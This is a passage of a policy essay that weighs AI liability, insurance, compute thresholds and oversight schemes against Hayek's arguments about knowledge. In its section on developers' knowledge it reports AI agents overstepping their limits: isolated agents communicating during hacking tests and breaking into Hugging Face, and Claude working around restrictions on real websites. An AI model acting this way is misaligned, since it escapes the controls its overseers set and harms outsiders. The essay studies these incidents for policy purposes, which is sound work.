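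His main point still stands, because ignorance of a danger is no evidence of safety. But people can make the same mistake about regulation. Nobody knows how many medicines a long pause would keep researchers from discovering, or what a government would do with control over the technology, and this ignorance doesn't make a pause safe. Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that the argument for freedom is that we should "leave room for the unforeseeable free growth". An irreversible disaster would end that growth, and permanent control by one authority could too.

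### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, looks like a remedy both sides could accept. It puts a price on harm to strangers, and no official has to predict anything. Weil argues that it therefore works even when people disagree about the risks, and that it draws on developers' expertise instead of the government's.

Much depends on the kind of liability. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil points out that courts interpret this narrowly. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built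 the system at all. Under strict liability, which Weil prefers, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet.

Neither rule solves the problem in the invented example, where the developer can pay only 1% of the damage. An essay in Noema gives the hypothetical case of an AI system that kills a million people. Any adequate damages award would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater.

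In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging companies for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an AI system running a trial of a risky drug deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. The company would then pay that full $2 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, with $20 million going to each of the 100 participants.

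That sum is large enough only if such a release is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If only one release in ten did, each award would have to be ten times larger for companies to bear the full risk on average. In the earlier invented example, where the expected harm was $100 billion, the award would be $1 trillion, which is everything the developer has. Weil acknowledges that the proposal works poorly if warning accidents are unlikely. The proposal would also require changing the law, since courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the harm.

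Weil has a good answer to the objection that a jury can't estimate a catastrophe that didn't happen. A regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate, but earlier and with less evidence, because no system has failed yet. This answer applies Hayek's argument equally to both institutions, and it favours the court as long as the first failure is small.

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could release its system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. This is in effect a licence, but one issued by competing insurers with their own money at stake. The legislature would still have to decide how much cover each kind of model needs.

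Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, accept that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks and propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest buyers demanded would approximate a market price for catastrophe, but only up to the amount they were willing to lose. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits nuclear operators' liability. Weil rejects that model for AI because it would take the largest risks off the developers again.

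A proposal published by Lawfare would instead make all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Five companies as rich as the one in the invented example could together pay $5 trillion, or only 5% of the damage.

Liability can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because what they find may later be used against them in court. Society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse." He defends negligence as the main rule for courts but also wants regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral outside experts checking that developers investigate properly. This objection ought to trouble Hayek's followers in particular, since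 they value liability for using the knowledge that companies have.

In a September 2026 interview, the investor Joe Lonsdale called for AI companies to be liable for harm and attacked regulation. Another investor, David Sacks, promoted the interview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that Lonsdale was right about liability, but that this gave no support to his attack on regulation. Marcus argued that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both.

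Marcus had made a similar argument to the Senate in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies usually get captured by the industries they regulate and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that it was unclear how existing laws applied to AI. Hawley now supports regulation as well as liability, and his bill would require safety evaluations.

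The aviation example shows that liability and regulation can coexist, but not that AI needs both. A better reason to want some rules in advance is that developers can pay only limited damages. Weil, who wants to rely mainly on liability, agrees that it leaves gaps. For example, companies may be unable to stop hackers working for a foreign state, so Weil thinks some security rules and direct government help may be justified.

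### How few companies hold the knowledge

Acemoglu argues that AI may turn Hayek's case for decentralization into a case for regulation. He does not think AI will make central planning work, and he argues that even a computer that could do everything the market does would give whoever controlled it a dangerous amount of power. He writes that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible.

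He worries that the market itself may stop being decentralized. In 2023, he saw Google and Microsoft, whose business was already to centralize information, leading AI development. Language models might by their nature require a high degree of centralization, and much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same one. Control of data also keeps competitors out. He concludes that anyone who values decentralization may therefore have to embrace regulation instead of focusing only on its drawbacks.

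Acemoglu was right that there would be few leading companies, but the duopoly he described did not last. Ramakrishnan writes that a "handful" of companies dominate the frontier, and gives as examples OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of them in close partnership with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that prices can coordinate people only if each producer has to adapt to them and cannot control them. With so few companies at the frontier, that condition may not hold.

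This still doesn't make a case for licences. Acemoglu did not specify which regulations he wanted, and a rule that opened up access to data would spread knowledge, which a licence would not. Petti argues that AI safety rules would keep the technology "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly" and prevent the public from understanding it. Hayek observed in *The Road to Serfdom* that would-be monopolists regularly seek the state's help and often get it. A licence can have this effect even if nobody intends it, because a large company can more easily pay for lawyers and tests and withstand months of waiting.

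Open-weight models are the best evidence that the market remains open. Their developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares the best ones with publicly available closed models by finding when a closed model first scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

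Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a wider gap for cybersecurity, where a safety regulator would have more reason to worry. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, which suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

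On any of these figures, the leading companies don't have a lasting monopoly on what AI can do, but they may still have one on knowledge of how to build it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads the weights can study how the model behaves but can't see everything that went into it.

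The short gap also weakens licensing in a single country. If an American agency refused to let a company release a model, people might be able to download a foreign one of similar ability within months. The agency would gain some time to prepare, which could be valuable, but it could not by itself keep the capability out of circulation.

Spreading the technology more widely, however, makes the externality worse. If the developer in the invented example had only a tenth of the wealth, it could pay at most $100 billion, and it would find the project worthwhile at any chance of disaster below 1 in 10, rather than below 1 in 100. Developers also cannot recall open weights once they have published them. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold a company liable if terrorists used a modified copy of its model to build a biological weapon. But if the published model helped rivals catch up, and the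 added competition made another company careless, Weil sees no plausible way to hold the first company liable.

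## What safety rules need to know and who knows it

Courts, insurers and licensing officials would all have to judge how dangerous an AI system is. Hayek accepted that a central body can gather scientific knowledge but argued that it cannot gather local knowledge, so it matters which kind this judgement needs.

### Networks that nobody designed

In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball calls large neural networks "spontaneous orders", Hayek's term for systems whose order nobody consciously designed. Markets are Hayek's main example. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a training program adjusts automatically, and its makers often discover only afterwards what it can do. Ball mentions an early predecessor of ChatGPT, trained only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. It turned out to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable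 ones as well as the best systems of its day.

Ball concludes that the specific capabilities of the next generation of models are hard to predict. This counts equally against officials and developers who claim to know in advance which designs are safe.

However, neural networks differ from markets in a way that helps regulators. A market's facts are scattered, but every number in a neural network is stored on its developer's computers, where researchers can copy it, change it and repeat the same test ten thousand times. Researchers still lack a theory of what the numbers mean. Leaving decisions to Hayek's "man on the spot" does not fill this scientific gap, because nobody has that theory.

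Researchers can already make something like Hayek's pattern predictions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text before developers train it further to be useful. But no one can tell from a forecast of general strength whether the model will help a terrorist or ignore an instruction to stop.

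Some of the knowledge that safety rules need is local. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), points out that the engineers who build a general model cannot anticipate or test every use people will find for it. Whether an agent obeys its instructions is mostly a scientific question. But how much damage it does when it disobeys depends on which systems it can access, and a hospital knows more about its own computers than the developer does.

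### Counting operations

Some legislators, unable to measure how dangerous a model is, have set thresholds based on the number of calculations used to train it. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be in the most capable, riskiest class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26, ten times as high.

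Hayek complained that social scientists treat whatever they can measure as important, and the same complaint can be made about a compute threshold. Its defenders can reply that it only has to identify, early and with little effort, the models that somebody should examine, not measure danger. But it fails even at this if many of the most capable models fall below it.

Anthropic's announcement of 4 December 2026 suggests that many do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. One reply notes that because Kaplan said only "most", the company's largest models may still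 be above that number.

The announcement also surprised outsiders. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret from competitors, so a regulator has to get the number of operations from the company, even though it looks like an objective trigger.

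Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25. McCandlish argued that relying on 10^26 had left that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. According to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state officials gave a different reason, saying the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. If both explanations are right, a lower compute threshold would close only one of the law's two gaps.

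A lower threshold would also go out of date quickly. In 2025, Ball estimated that AI algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year, or roughly a fivefold improvement. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about 17 months of such improvements.

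Critics of the lower threshold worry about the companies it would cover. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that compliance costs would give richer laboratories an advantage over small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He has a point about the threshold's long-term effect, because a fixed number covers more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, while better algorithms let some of the most capable models stay below it.

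Pretraining loss might be a better measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based on it, among other measurements. But Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to push harder on reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

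Ball would regulate companies instead of models, since developers now update their models almost weekly. A rule could then cover a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its largest product. California partly takes this company-based approach by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but a new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape those duties.

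### What the developers themselves know

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

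Both companies had full access to their own systems, and their staff work as closely with the technology as anyone, but they still failed to keep the agents inside the limits they had set. Developers do know the most, but in these cases their knowledge wasn't enough, which weakens the argument for leaving decisions to them on that basis.

A defender of trial and error can answer that people survived these mistakes and learned from them. Anthropic, for instance, suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. But outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the trial bore some of the consequences. Ball argues in a newsletter essay that market pressure will make AI safer because people won't use unreliable systems where money and reputations are at stake. That pressure works poorly against accidents during testing, when customers don't yet have a product to reject.

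Many people inside the laboratories have said they need help. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that Thierer cited, warns that AI research done by AI could speed up development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. One copy from July lists 1,171 signers. MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) put the number above 1,200 on 29 July, and Thierer put it above 1,300 two months later. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

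The statement's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down, but do not ask for a slowdown on any particular date. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC11, went further and described the statement as urging the government to slow AI development.

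The signers' reasons are partly about knowledge and partly about incentives. They admit that they can't predict how much automation will speed up research. They also write that competition puts each AI company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, even if its staff believe that everyone should be more careful. Hayek's tin users face the opposite incentive, because a higher price is enough to make them economize.

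In September, the heads of the four biggest laboratories went further and endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Sceptics suspect that the companies stand to gain from the rules they ask for. In October, Sacks attacked what he called an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft that, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Choosing those thresholds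 means deciding how much risk to accept, and a company that would be bound by the rule is a poor judge of that.

McCandlish answers that a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. This weakens the charge but doesn't refute it, since a rule can cover more of a large company's models and still hurt a small competitor more. Suspicion about developers' motives is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of anyone's motives.

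### How overseers could learn more

If officials know too little and developers cannot be the only judges, some other overseer has to obtain the developers' knowledge and keep it up to date. The main proposals differ in how much power they give that overseer.

| Arrangement | Must companies take part? | Who chooses the overseer? | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | The company | Look inside the company and publish findings |
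| Regulatory markets | Yes | The company, from those the government licenses | Set detailed requirements and penalize violations |
| Private governance | No | The company, from those the government authorizes | Certify the company, which gives it legal protection |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above the thresholds | The state | Require disclosures and reports of serious incidents |

Embedded evaluators come closest to satisfying Hayek's argument because they work where the knowledge is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would track how much of Anthropic's research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic gave six METR staff members such access in October 2026. It cannot veto their reports, though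 it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with four organizations, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

An evaluator working inside a company can learn things that no official would think to request, such as which experiments failed and what worries the engineers. But the companies invited these evaluators and could stop inviting them, and a developer with more to hide doesn't have to invite any. Because METR works at both companies, it can compare them, but if it overlooks a danger at one, it may also overlook it at the other. Evaluators also can't report what nobody at the company knows.

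Hadfield and Clark want oversight to be compulsory and overseers to compete. In their regulatory markets, a government sets a target outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it, and every company must buy the services of one. The private regulators work out the methods. One that oversees banks might build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI performs.

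This divides the work sensibly. Elected governments choose how much risk to accept, and private regulators compete to find ways to control it. But the scheme depends on results the government can check. It can count car accidents, but it can't judge private regulators by their record of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. A company may also shop for the most lenient regulator, as banks selling mortgage securities before 2008 could shop for a favourable credit rating. The government would still need its own experts to notice this.

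Ball proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, which could certify that a developer meets a high standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than government agencies. He also thinks companies would share safety information more readily with a neutral body than with a regulator that might use it against them, or with competitors, since sharing it directly could break antitrust law.

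The best feature of Ball's scheme is that it would draw on knowledge that several companies hold separately. Its weakness is that careful developers are the most likely to join, while protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer with few assets to lose. For developers that do join, the protection removes some of the financial pressure that liability would provide, so the scheme then depends on how strict the certifiers are. Ball promises safeguards against a race to the bottom among them.

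Overseers of every kind will probably use AI themselves, and some economists think it could strengthen central decision-makers. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data and process far more of it than people can, which weakens Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to the man on the spot. Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that even a superintelligent system would have imperfect information and face an uncertain future. The real world, he writes, is not like the board game Go, where the whole board is visible and the rules never change. Both sides are partly right about AI safety. AI could help a regulator handle the volume of information, for example by reading millions of test records. But the regulator still couldn't learn from them how people will use a model that has not been released, and it would also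 be relying on a system it doesn't fully understand.

Another approach is to accept that the first rules will be wrong and write them so that they produce the information needed to correct them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 this way in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence so that the state can check it. As passed, it also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year. The EU's Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new law.

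This is a good answer to Dickinson's worry that a legislator's guess becomes fixed in law. The states can also learn from each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the similar laws that New York and Illinois have passed. But revision works only if the first version collects the right information, and California's reporting rule did not cover the most important incident of its first year. Governments also need people who can do the revising, and they have to compete for them with the companies they regulate. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Ball has moved to OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Michael Chen to California's emergency services office.

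In an essay first published in AI Frontiers in May 2025, Toner tries to reconcile safety with the freedom to experiment. She counts the 2023 campaign for licensing among the ideas that favour control too much. In August 2023, she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, where the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at the time. But she thinks opponents of control have their own reason to fear advanced AI, because decentralized experiment would end if AI systems or a small group of people took power.

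Toner looks for rules that let people act on their own knowledge and protect criticism, and suggests transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits. These would give information to people outside both the companies and the government, including rival researchers who might notice what an official missed. They would not stop a company that ignored the criticism. Toner doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and she concedes in a footnote that if some single invention could destroy civilization, people are probably doomed anyway. She also wants "some precautionary friction" before developers release the weights of frontier models. Whoever decides how much friction to require, and for which models, would need to know a good deal about the models.
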